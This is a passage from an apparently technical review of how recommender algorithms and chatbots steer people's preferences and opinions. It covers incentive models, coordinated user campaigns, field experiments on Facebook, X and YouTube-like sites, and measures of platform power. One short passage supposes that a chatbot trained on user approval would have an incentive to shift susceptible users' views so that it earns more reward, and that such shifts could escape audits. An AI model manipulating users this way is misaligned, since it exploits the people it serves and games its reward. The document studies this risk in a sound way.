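The baseline can vary by setting, and for a teaching system it might be a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran also warn that no intervention can be the wrong baseline for someone already heading into addiction. The system must also not make factual beliefs less accurate, and the person must be someone who would endorse the outcome afterwards. The converted Bob would endorse his own conversion, so the endorsement condition is weak unless the budget stops the change first. The proposal is a sketch, without tested values for the limits.

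Judging how a change came about may be more practical than judging its size. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the system's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. Conversations may contain some evidence of such reflection, but click records contain almost none.

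### From one user to a whole population

All these penalties apply to one person at a time. A mean-field version would use the Wasserstein distance to compare the distribution of preferences under the new policy with the distribution under the baseline.

Suppose half the users of a news app visit in the morning and have an interest in politics of 0.8. The other half visit in the evening and have an interest of 0.2. Under the baseline, neither group would change. A new policy could have any of these effects:

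| Effect of the policy | Change in the mean | Wasserstein distance | Average individual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two groups exchange interests | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Everyone moves to 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Everyone's interest rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If most political news comes out in the evening, the app might gain 0.1 units of engagement per user from the exchange. A penalty on the distribution alone would not prevent the exchange at any weight, because the distribution does not change. A penalty on individual change would prevent it at any weight above 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Polls miss this kind of change, and here optimising for engagement would favour it.

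Comparing only averages is worse, because it also misses the second row. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests that less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy, which would give a system an incentive to make preferences more uniform. The influence budget also misses changes that leave the average the same, even for a single user. If a policy sends someone who would have stayed at 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, the expected preference is still 0.5 and the measured gap is zero. The 2022 distance can also cancel out across users, since it is positive for some and negative for others. A penalty on individuals should therefore take the absolute value of each person's change before averaging.

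A limit on average individual change also limits the Wasserstein distance. A stricter limit on the distribution may still be worthwhile, because some harms, such as a loss of diversity, affect the whole population. The distribution is also easier to check. An experiment cannot observe the same person under both policies at once, so it yields two distributions but doesn't show how each person's outcome would differ between the policies. The Wasserstein distance between the distributions is therefore only a lower bound on the average individual change.

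Platforms can get closer to the true figure by comparing users who started out alike. Among the evening users, interest would be 0.8 under the new policy and 0.2 under the baseline, a distance of 0.6. Adding up these distances over groups with similar initial preferences gives a penalty that would reflect the exchange. Using smaller groups reveals more of the shift but makes the estimates noisier.

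Social influence makes the baseline harder still to estimate, because each person's baseline then depends on what everyone else sees. Suppose a user's interest in politics settles halfway between the level their feed promotes and their friends' average. The ordinary feed promotes a level of 0.8, and a random feed promotes 0.4. With everyone on the ordinary feed, interest settles at 0.8. Moving one user to the random feed lowers their interest to 0.6, but moving everyone lowers it to 0.4. A simulation that changes one user's feed at a time would therefore find only half of the recommender's effect, and the penalty would be too small.

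## Users who learn and respond to being steered

In most of the models so far, content changes users by fixed rules, and users don't choose how to respond. Real users also notice what a platform rewards with discounts, points or visibility, and adjust their behaviour. A system that anticipates this can steer them by changing the rewards for each choice.

### The smallest bonus that works

A hypothetical video service offers short clips and documentaries, and each user watches one or the other every evening. A clip is worth 0.7 to everyone and a documentary 0.5. A bonus of 0.2 for watching the documentary makes the two equally attractive, and a larger one makes the documentary the better choice. To keep users watching documentaries, the service has to offer each of them slightly more than 0.2 every evening, because clips become the better choice again as soon as it stops.

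The bonus can be temporary if people like to watch what others watch. Suppose a clip is worth 0.5 and a documentary is worth 0.3 + 0.6m, where m is the share of users who choose documentaries. The smallest bonus needed to make documentaries worth as much as clips is 0.2 when nobody watches documentaries, 0.08 when a fifth of users do, and zero once a third do. Without a bonus, the population can settle on clips, worth 0.5 to each user, or on documentaries, worth 0.9.

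*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies how much money it takes to move people to a better equilibrium. With unlimited money the problem is trivial, but a fixed total fails if the game lasts long enough. In the example, viewers could watch documentaries until the money ran out and then all return to clips, and none of them would have chosen badly. A total that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is enough, so the average payment per round can fall towards zero.

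The payments make the target each person's best choice whatever the others do. In the example, a standing offer of 0.25 − 0.6m, or nothing once that turns negative, keeps documentaries ahead by at least 0.05. The offer costs nothing once everyone watches documentaries. Before then, it costs at most about 0.026 per user per evening, because few people collect the bonus while it is high.

### What no-regret learning means

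A user's regret is the gap between their total reward and what they would have received from the best single behaviour in hindsight, kept up throughout. Someone who watches clips for 1,000 evenings when documentaries would have given 0.05 more reward per evening has a regret of 50. A no-regret learner can make many mistakes, but their regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so their average regret per round tends to zero.

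Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, apply this idea to a mean-field game, where each user responds to the distribution of everyone's behaviour. They assume that users have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not only over the whole period, because otherwise a user who had done well early on could ignore a new incentive for a long time. Simple learning algorithms meet this condition, with a regret of roughly √T after T rounds. They justify the assumption with such algorithms and earlier theory, not with evidence about people. The assumption is still weaker than assuming that users always find the best response immediately.

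### Paying a population to reach a target

In each round, before it knows what users will choose, a mediator sets how much it will pay for each behaviour, depending on how the whole population behaves. Afterwards it sees the population's distribution, one random user's choices, and a noisy measure of how much that user enjoyed them. Widmer and colleagues judge the mediator by two totals across rounds. The steering gap is the total shortfall from the best outcome, by the mediator's own measure of value, and the steering cost is the sum of each round's average payment per user.

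In the simplest case, users care only about the payments, and the mediator knows how each choice affects a user's later situation. If μ is the current distribution and μ* the target, the mediator pays

$$R(\mu)=\mu^*-\mu+\|\mu^*-\mu\|_\infty .$$

The last term adds the largest gap for any behaviour to every payment, so that none is negative. Suppose the mediator wants 70 per cent of users to watch documentaries and the rest to watch clips, but only 20 per cent watch documentaries now. The gaps are 0.5 for documentaries and −0.5 for clips, so a user earns 1 for watching a documentary and nothing for watching a clip. When 60 per cent watch documentaries, the payment for a documentary falls to 0.2, and at 70 per cent the payments stop.

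The proof uses the fact that the average user's shortfall in earnings, compared with someone who followed the target mix, equals the squared distance between the two distributions. At 20 per cent, the average user earns 0.2, while someone who followed the target mix would earn 0.7, and the difference is 0.5 = 0.5² + 0.5². If regret is low, the sum of these squared distances must therefore grow slowly. With a regret of √T, both the total gap and the total payment grow no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, and their averages shrink like $T^{-1/4}$.

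This guarantee is slow, since cutting the average bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. That is plausible if a round is one recommendation, but not if it is a day. Users may converge much faster than the bound guarantees.

### What the mediator has to learn

A real platform would not know how users' choices move them from one situation to the next, such as from casual viewer to regular, so it might set a target that users cannot reach. The mediator therefore aims for a policy, meaning a mix of choices in each situation, and pays according to how far the observed choices depart from it. It picks the policy using the most favourable model that still fits its data. Either the outcome is as good as the model predicted, or the mediator learns that the model was wrong.

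The mediator changes its target only when it has doubled its data on some choice in some situation. With two steps per round, three situations and two choices, it changes target at most about 240 times in a million rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap and payment still grow no faster than $T^{3/4}$. But until the mediator has learned enough, it may steer people towards behaviour that turns out to be worse.

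When users have tastes of their own, the average payment no longer has to fall to zero. Widmer and colleagues compare their cost with that of a "sandboxing" payment, which tops up every choice to the highest possible enjoyment so that users become indifferent. If that maximum is 1, clips worth 0.7 get 0.3 and documentaries worth 0.5 get 0.5. Keeping everyone on documentaries then costs 0.5 per evening, although a bonus of just over 0.2 for documentaries would be enough. The theorem limits only how far the cost can exceed this baseline, and the researchers acknowledge that cheaper schemes may exist.

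The mediator also has to estimate users' enjoyment. It deliberately guesses low where it has little data, so it pays more for unfamiliar choices.

In this model, the crowd can affect how rewarding a choice is, but not how a user's situation changes. If the situation were an opinion, this would exclude the peer influence that most opinion models depend on. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) covers games in which everyone's actions alter a shared environment and so change future costs. It combines learning users' preferences from noisy responses with steering users towards the social optimum, but only for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

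### One user against the system

The mediator's scheme is cheap because a change in the payment rule alters everyone's incentives at once, while a single user barely affects the population. With a million users, one person who switches to documentaries changes the share of users watching them by a millionth.

In the example with a 70 per cent target, users collect nothing once they reach it. If they kept the share of documentaries at 35 per cent instead, watching a documentary would earn 0.7 and the average user would collect 0.245 every evening, indefinitely. But each user could then earn 0.7 by watching only documentaries, without noticeably affecting the payment. If enough users did so, the share would reach the target and the payments would stop. The no-regret assumption rules out users jointly keeping the share low, because each one would be passing up a better individual choice.

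### Boosting what the recommender suppresses

On TikTok, readers have organised to engage with books by marginalised authors that they believe the algorithm suppresses. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models such campaigns on a recommender that uses collaborative filtering, which predicts one user's tastes from the ratings of others.

The recommender measures the strength of each pattern in the table of users' ratings by its singular value and keeps only those above a limit α. If a minority's tastes have nothing in common with the majority's and all fall below α, the majority get their favourites and the minority get popular items they do not want.

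The remedy is for c majority users to give a niche item a rating η instead of their honest zero. The researchers prove that this works for an item whose fans like nothing else if η is lower than every majority user's rating of their own favourite, and

$$\alpha^2<\min\{\sigma^2,\ \eta^2c+s\}-\eta\sqrt{n}\,A .$$

Here σ is the strength of the weakest majority pattern, s is the sum of the fans' squared ratings, n is the number of popular items, and A is the largest total rating the helpers give any one popular item. Helpers with varied tastes are therefore more useful than helpers who share a favourite.

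For example, suppose 10,000 mainstream readers each like one of 100 popular books and rate it 1, with 100 readers per book. A niche book has 25 fans, who also rate it 1, and the recommender's limit is 7. Each popular book's pattern has strength √100 = 10, but the niche book's has only √25 = 5, so its fans never see it. If two readers of each popular book agree to help, then c = 200 and A = 2, and any η between 0.4 and 1 is guaranteed to work. At η = 0.5, the squared strength of the niche pattern rises from 25 to about 71, above the squared limit of 49. One helper alone would raise it to about 25.2.

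The platform gains too, whether it values accurate recommendations or engagement. The engagement result is true by definition, because the model measures engagement as the sum of all ratings, including insincere ones.

### The evidence from books and playlists

To test the idea on real records, Fedorova and colleagues trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users of GoodReads, a book-cataloguing site. Given four young-adult books published in 2015, the model had to pick the two that a user had added to their shelf. The researchers then altered the training data to simulate a campaign joined by 80 per cent of the readers of very popular books. Each participant shelved one of ten little-known target books and recorded an interaction with one, three or seven earlier books by the target authors.

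The test used readers who had actually shelved a target book, with books by popular authors as the wrong options. The original model recommended the target in 47 of 149 cases. After the smallest campaign, the model recommended it in 145, and larger campaigns brought no further gain. On the general test set, the share of fully correct answers fell from 66.9 per cent to between 64.0 and 65.1 per cent.

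These success rates cover only readers who wanted the target books. The model may simply have learned to recommend those books whenever they appeared, and the general test would seldom reveal this because its wrong options were random books. Participation of 80 per cent is also far higher than most campaigns could achieve. The researchers expect smaller groups to succeed, but the cost of retraining kept them from testing many cases.

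Earlier evidence from music suggests that a small group can be enough to influence a recommender. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who each add one song to a playlist they own, using a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had used and training it on a million Spotify playlists. Fans who controlled less than 0.01 per cent of the data got the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that occurred equally often, by placing it just before a popular track or just after a rare one. Putting it at the same position in every playlist achieved little.

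In a survey of 100 American users in May 2025, Fedorova and colleagues found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Of the 20 who had interacted, 16 mentioned promoting sources they liked or morally supported. Of the 20 who had avoided content, eight wanted to keep harmful material from spreading. The sample is small. Because the questions concerned individual acts, the survey shows that some users are willing to influence others, but not that they can organise to do so.

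### When a campaign protects and when it steers

Readers can boost a book almost as well when it has no fans. In the example, 200 readers who rated an unwanted book at 0.6 would still lift it above the recommender's limit. Its total rating would be 120, compared with 100 for each popular book. Since the recommender breaks ties by popularity, it would now recommend this book to everyone whose tastes it had failed to learn.

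The model's ratings cannot fall below zero, so they show no loss when these people get one unwanted item instead of another, but the harm could be serious if the item were a false health claim. Fedorova and colleagues leave bots and coordinated negative reviews to later work.

Coordination protects users when it reveals demand that the recommender missed, but users can also coordinate to fake demand and so steer others. A platform can't tell which is happening from the number of participants. Fake accounts are a warning sign, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner contrast fans who edit their own playlists with attackers who inject false profiles. But real people can also promote something that nobody else wants. A platform could show the promoted item to a small random sample of users outside the campaign and stop promoting it if they show no interest. This would work better for songs than for political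 content, because a political lie may interest many people.

Collective action can also help people who don't take part, whereas a legal right to opt out protects only those who use it. But collective action depends on others knowing about the minority and caring enough to help.

### Paid behaviour and changed minds

Neither the steering model nor the GoodReads experiment is evidence that a system can change what people believe or want. In the steering model, payments change what people do but not how much they would enjoy each choice under the same conditions, so a user who watches documentaries for the bonus may still prefer clips. The helpers in the GoodReads experiment are even further from a change of mind, since they deliberately give ratings that feign an interest they lack.

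Stopping the bonus does not always reveal whether viewers' tastes have changed. Viewers whose tastes stayed the same would return to clips if they didn't care what others watched, but those who enjoy company would stay with documentaries as long as others did. Researchers would have to ask what viewers would choose if nobody else were watching.

The cost of payments can nevertheless give a platform a reason to change tastes. A bonus of 0.2 every evening costs 73 per user per year. If a campaign costing less than 73 per user could permanently raise users' enjoyment of documentaries by slightly more than 0.2, it would pay for itself within the year. A mediator that minimised total spending and could influence tastes would choose the campaign, so limiting only payments could encourage the preference shifts that other safeguards try to prevent.

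## What experiments on live feeds and chatbots show

In the models, the equations and chosen parameters determine how far people's opinions move. Since 2020, several teams have changed what real people see on live platforms, or close imitations of them, and then asked them about their opinions. Some teams found no effect and others found small ones. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams changed very different amounts of content for very different lengths of time.

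### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The largest tests took place around the 2020 American presidential election, when academics ran experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and had no power to block publication. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a less one-sided feed makes people less polarised. For three months, Facebook gave a lower rank to all content from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning, for a random half of the participants. After the election, 23,377 participants completed a survey.

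Like-minded sources supplied 53.7 per cent of what the control group saw and 36.2 per cent of what the treated group saw. The treatment did not detectably change any of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included ideological extremity and affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party). Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the team could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight.

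Treated users reacted to a larger fraction of the like-minded posts they still saw. They may have been compensating for seeing fewer of them, or the posts that remained after the demotion may have been the ones they liked best.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced algorithmic ranking on Facebook and Instagram with reverse chronological order. Users then spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Another experiment reduced the number of reshared posts and also did not change attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with Andrew Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

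One reason for the null results is that Facebook feeds contain little politics. Nyhan and colleagues found that political content made up only 6.9 per cent of the median user's feed. The average treated participant saw about 51 fewer like-minded items a day than the average control participant. If 7 per cent of those were political, the treatment removed three or four political items a day. Participants could also follow the bitter election through television, friends and the rest of the internet.

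### Reranking hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, selected posts by what they expressed rather than by who posted them. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded, without X's involvement.

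A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and classed the post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered those of the treated groups for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics.

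Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group, and those who saw more gave ratings 2.48 degrees colder, according to the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first effect and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the second. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects with about three years of change in American affective polarisation. However, they ran their final survey the day after the treatment ended, so they could not tell whether a shift produced in a week would last a month.

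The amount of hostile content removed may explain much of the difference from the Facebook results. Participants on X viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 10.6 per cent, or roughly 17, were hostile. The extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent, or about 15 a day. The Facebook treatment removed only 1.24 items a day that Meta's classifier labelled uncivil. The two categories are not the same, but the extension removed roughly ten times as many posts. The X study also admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political.

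Inserting posts raised exposure by 23 per cent, or only about four extra posts a day, and had about the same effect as removing 15. Nyhan and colleagues, who for ethical reasons reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, had warned of such an asymmetry, in which increasing it might polarise people more than reducing it calms them. The intervals on X are too wide to settle whether the asymmetry is real, and posts inserted because they agree with the reader may be unusually persuasive.

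About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, even though they had consented to a study. Ordinary users would probably not notice either if a platform changed their feeds in the same way. A safeguard that relies on user complaints would therefore miss this kind of influence.

The experiment also offers evidence on how much engagement a platform would lose by penalising polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. But the group shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of posts, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group, and reposted 0.46 per cent, compared with 0.74. These differences could be due to chance. If they were real, a company would lose a sixth of its likes and more than a third of its reposts, so it would want a larger trial before concluding that the change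 doesn't reduce engagement.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid active American users to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 who finished had previously used the chronological feed, and the rest had used the algorithmic one. The study could therefore test the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

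Switching on X's feed algorithm moved users 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction on an overall index of political attitudes. Users who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Party identification and affective polarisation did not change. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, describes the effects as small by the usual statistical conventions.

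Switching the algorithm off did not undo this. The estimated effect on the same index was 0.017 standard deviations, still in the conservative direction. Its p-value implies a 95 per cent interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, and a reversal of 0.12 would lie far outside it.

The algorithm may have had this effect by changing which accounts people followed. It showed 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following a larger number of conservative activists. Afterwards, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched, although this estimate comes from a small subsample.

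In the averaging models, this amounts to a change in the weights $w_{ij}$, which describe who listens to whom. Switching off the algorithm ends its direct influence on opinions but leaves the new weights in place. Most of the control models keep these weights fixed, so they would underestimate how long the effects of a temporary policy can last if it also changes whom people follow.

The same mechanism could explain some of the null results from 2020. Participants had been receiving recommendations on Facebook for years, and may have found many of the accounts they followed that way. An experiment that then removes the algorithm measures only how much of its influence is reversible, which may be very little even if the total influence was large.

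Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their results could instead reflect differences between the people who chose the chronological feed and those who did not. Those who chose it were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the two groups could differ in unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. A cleaner test would switch the algorithm on for a random group and later switch it off for a random half of that group.

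X's algorithm shifted average opinion, unlike a personalised recommender that changes individuals' opinions but leaves the average the same. It raised the conservative share of the political content that Democrats saw from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent, and the share that Republicans and Independents saw from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent. This is the case in which the catalogue's average position differs from the audience's. Democrats' opinions hardly moved, though the sample was too small for a reliable comparison between parties. The slant could be different under another owner, or under the same owner in a different year.

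Comparisons of averages would detect a shift in one direction but could miss changes that cancel out. Nyhan and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring ideological extremity, which would have risen if people on both sides had moved away from the centre, and by testing 272 subgroup effects, none of which was significant. These tests could still have missed changes in random directions that were unrelated to anything the researchers knew about the participants.

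### Twenty-three minutes of slanted recommendations

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a close copy of YouTube with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose each of the next from four recommendations. A slanted recommender offered three videos on the same side as the video just watched and one on the other side, while a balanced one offered two of each. Each choice affected the next recommendations, as in the closed loop of the models.

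The four experiments had 8,883 participants, who watched for about 23 minutes on average. The slanted recommender changed what people watched and sometimes for how long, but it had little effect on their opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05, both in the conservative direction. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by giving some participants a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos. They ended up with the same opinions as participants whose videos stayed equally extreme throughout.

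The treatment was mild, however. It raised the share of chosen videos that matched participants' own views by about 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives, or about a quarter of a video and half a video, respectively, over four choices. Liu and colleagues point out that 23 minutes is long for this kind of research, since the median exposure in comparable studies was 101 seconds, and that the choice of first video did shift moderates' opinions slightly. A single sitting can therefore shift opinions, but the recommender made little difference to what participants watched.

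These figures allow a rough check of the single-user model described earlier, with a weight of 0.7 on the current opinion and 0.15 on each item. If every video counts as fully for or against, a 12-point change in the mix over four videos should move opinions by

$$\tfrac12\times0.24\times0.15\,(1+0.7+0.7^2+0.7^3)\approx0.046$$

on the study's scale. The factor 0.24 is the change in the average position of the videos, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the ½ converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.04. A weight of 0.15 per item is therefore probably too high for a familiar issue.

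The model's rule for clicks fits the data less well. Liberals and conservatives chose videos on their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than random choice would give. If people click with probability (1 + xp)/2, as the rule assumes, this would put them about 0.1 from neutral on a scale that runs to 1, even though Liu and colleagues had selected them as the most liberal and most conservative thirds of the sample. The preference was weak partly because viewers could not always tell a video's slant from its thumbnail. If clicks follow opinions this loosely on real platforms, a recommender that learns from them will take longer to estimate someone's opinion, and the loop will run more slowly than in the simulations.

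### A persuader that can answer back

A feed selects from what other people have written, while a chatbot writes its own messages and can respond to objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

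The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In a follow-up, the experts used a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments, but they still lost. They matched the AI only when it was limited to human reply speed and message length. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information more quickly.

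Limiting a chatbot's length and speed might therefore weaken its influence, but would also make it less useful to people who want a thorough answer. The contest also took place in text, which suits a machine that can write paragraphs in seconds, and the human persuaders couldn't use their faces and voices as a doorstep canvasser can. How far a whole population's opinions would move depends not only on who persuades better, but also on how many people have such conversations and how long the effects last.

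*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* followed its effects for 14 days. That is long enough to matter if a conversation takes place just before a vote, but too short to establish that the change is permanent.

Chatbots matter for a mean-field model because so many people can talk to the same one. Suppose a population takes advice from 10,000 equally popular human advisers, each of whom moves clients by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. Their leanings nearly cancel, and the population's average moves by about 1/√10,000 = 0.01 points. If everyone instead consults one chatbot whose leaning comes from the same distribution, the average moves by about 1 point. The chatbot's influence, like a celebrity's, does not average out, but the chatbot can also hold a separate conversation with each person.

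Those separate conversations remove two of the limits on earlier controllers. Unlike a single broadcast, a chatbot can start from each person's own position, and people often tell it what they think, so it depends less on clues such as clicks. But a user has to start the conversation, can end it, and can take the same question to a rival chatbot with a different slant.

A chatbot that learns from users' approval would also have an incentive to change users in ways that raise later rewards, as simulated recommenders learned to do. Conversation would help it find the users who are susceptible, and an ordinary experiment could easily miss the effect on them. If it moved 2 per cent of its users by 10 points on a 100-point scale and left the rest unchanged, the average shift would be 0.2 points. That is 0.01 standard deviations if opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points. Even the Facebook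 experiment could reliably detect effects on affective polarisation only if they were at least 0.019 standard deviations. Testing subgroups would help only if the researchers already knew what made those users susceptible. Auditors would do better to look for conversations in which the system behaves differently from usual, and then examine the users who had them.

### From two points to a share of the vote

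Small average effects are hard to judge until one converts them into numbers of people. As an illustration, let opinions on some proposal follow a bell curve with mean 48 and standard deviation 20 on a 100-point scale, and let everyone above 50 support it. Support is then 46.0 per cent. Now suppose that a chatbot or feed reaches 60 per cent of people, chosen without regard to their opinions, and moves each of them up by 2 points. Support among those people rises to 50 per cent, and overall support becomes

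$$0.4\times46.0\%+0.6\times50\%\approx48.4\%.$$

Nyhan and colleagues counted 231 million monthly Facebook users in the United States in late 2020. An increase of 2.4 percentage points among them would amount to about 5.5 million people. The proposal still loses here, but if the mean had started at 49.5, the same push would have raised support from 49.0 to 51.4 per cent.

The effect on support depends on the direction of the shifts. If half of those reached moved up by 2 points and half moved down by 2, support would stay at 46.0 per cent. The effect also depends on how opinions are distributed. A small push changes support less in a polarised population, because few people are close to 50. If the population consisted of two equal camps centred on 30 and 66, with the same overall mean and standard deviation as before, the original push would raise support by only 0.7 percentage points.

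Near the middle of a bell curve, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation moves about 4 per cent of people across the line between two answers. The effect of 0.12 standard deviations measured on X therefore corresponds to about 5 percentage points, which fits the differences of 4.7 to 7.4 points that Gauthier and colleagues found in individual political answers. A statistically small effect can thus be large in a close election. Similarly, a null result that rules out only effects above 0.12 standard deviations cannot exclude a shift of 3 or 4 points in support, though most of the Facebook estimates were much closer to zero than that.

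### What randomising individuals misses

The feed experiments randomly assigned individuals to a changed or unchanged feed and compared the two groups. This comparison measures the effect of changing everyone's feed only if one person's feed does not influence anyone else's opinion. Most models in this field include such influence, which statisticians call interference.

Suppose a new feed directly moves its user's opinion by 2 points, and everyone also moves by half of the population's average shift. Giving everyone the feed would then move opinions by 4 points, but a small trial would measure only half of that, as in the simulation that changed one user's feed at a time. A larger trial would also measure 2 points, because if half the population got the new feed, those users would move by 3 points and the others by 1.

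Interference can also make an experiment overstate the effect. If people react against one another, each moving against the average shift by half its size, a full rollout moves the population by only 1.33 points.

Researchers could detect interference by varying the share of people treated in each community. In the first example, people who keep the old feed move by 0.2 points where 10% of their community has the new one, and by 1.8 points where 90% has it. This method works if communities are fairly separate, as towns or schools are. It would work much less well on X, where people follow accounts from all over the country.

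Experiments on a few thousand users also leave the supply of posts unchanged. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that studies like that of Guess and colleagues do not cover how ranking gives people a reason to write different posts. The same paper reports that people felt better about their own political side and worse about the other after reading posts chosen for engagement than after reading posts in chronological order.

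If X demoted hostile posts for everyone, their authors would notice they were reaching fewer people. Some would probably tone down their posts, and the effect would then grow beyond the 2 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues measured. Others would learn to write hostile posts that the classifier misses. A week-long trial on a few hundred feeds gives authors no reason to change how they write.

Slow drift is a third gap. Imagine an algorithm that moves average opinion by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After three months the shift is 0.03, as small as most of the Facebook estimates. Whether it matters depends on how quickly people return to their earlier opinions:

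| Share of the accumulated shift lost each month | After 3 months | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.027 | 0.10 |

A three-month experiment could not tell the two cases apart, though after five years the shift in one is six times the shift in the other. Nyhan and colleagues found that the effect of their treatment did not vary with how long people had been on Facebook, but they say their design cannot capture effects that build up over years.

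### Measured parameters and guesses

The experiments fill in some of the numbers that the models need and leave others open:

| Quantity in the models | What experiments have measured | What modellers still have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Control over what people see | Hostile posts cut by 91% on X, like-minded sources by a third on Facebook | How authors respond when a change applies to everyone |
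| Short-run pull of content | About 2 degrees in a week and 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks on X | The pull on other platforms and on less familiar issues |
| Link between opinions and clicks | Own side chosen 4 to 5 points more often than by chance | The link when a post's slant is obvious |
| Response to opposing views | Both less and more polarisation, in different field experiments | When people move towards such views and when away |
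| Anchoring | Support from discussion groups | How fast people return to earlier opinions after a feed changes |
| Influence of peers | Support from discussion groups | Its strength on a large platform |

The entry on opposing views comes from Piccardi and colleagues' summary of earlier work. It is important for safeguards because the effect of opposing views can determine whether a more diverse feed helps or harms, as in Araújo's simulations.

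Short experiments are best at measuring the pull of content. In the models, however, the eventual shift in opinion depends on the strength of that pull relative to anchoring, so a weak pull does not by itself mean that a platform has little influence. The seven-week experiment on X is the best evidence so far that an ordinary commercial algorithm can move average opinion on a live platform, but its results cannot be used to calculate where opinions would settle after seven years. To find that out, researchers would have to keep surveying the same people after the treatment ends and record whether they still follow the accounts it led them to.

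## Measuring and regulating a platform's power to steer

A regulator who wants to limit a platform's influence needs a measure that doesn't require knowing the platform's objective or how opinions form. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) propose measuring the largest average change that a firm could cause in individuals through the actions available to it. They call this performative power, after performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict.

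### The largest change a platform could cause

Let F be the set of actions the platform could take, such as the ranking rules it could adopt. For each user u in a population U, z(u) is whatever the regulator cares about under the current rule, and $z_f(u)$ is the same quantity under rule f. Performative power is

$$P=\sup_{f\in F}\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u),z_f(u))\big],$$

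where "sup" means the largest value that any action in F can reach or approach.

Suppose that a video service has ten users and could replace its current ranking with rule A or rule B. The regulator measures minutes of political video watched per week. These numbers are invented:

| Users | Current rule | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 30 | 50 | 35 |
| 5–8 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| 9–10 | 90 | 90 | 95 |

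Rule A changes eight users by 20 minutes each, which averages 16 minutes across all users. Rule B changes everyone by 5 minutes. The service's performative power is the larger average, 16 minutes. Under rule A the population's average stays at 54 minutes because the rises and falls cancel. These changes still count towards P because the formula takes each person's distance before averaging. P therefore includes changes that a poll could miss but a panel survey could detect.

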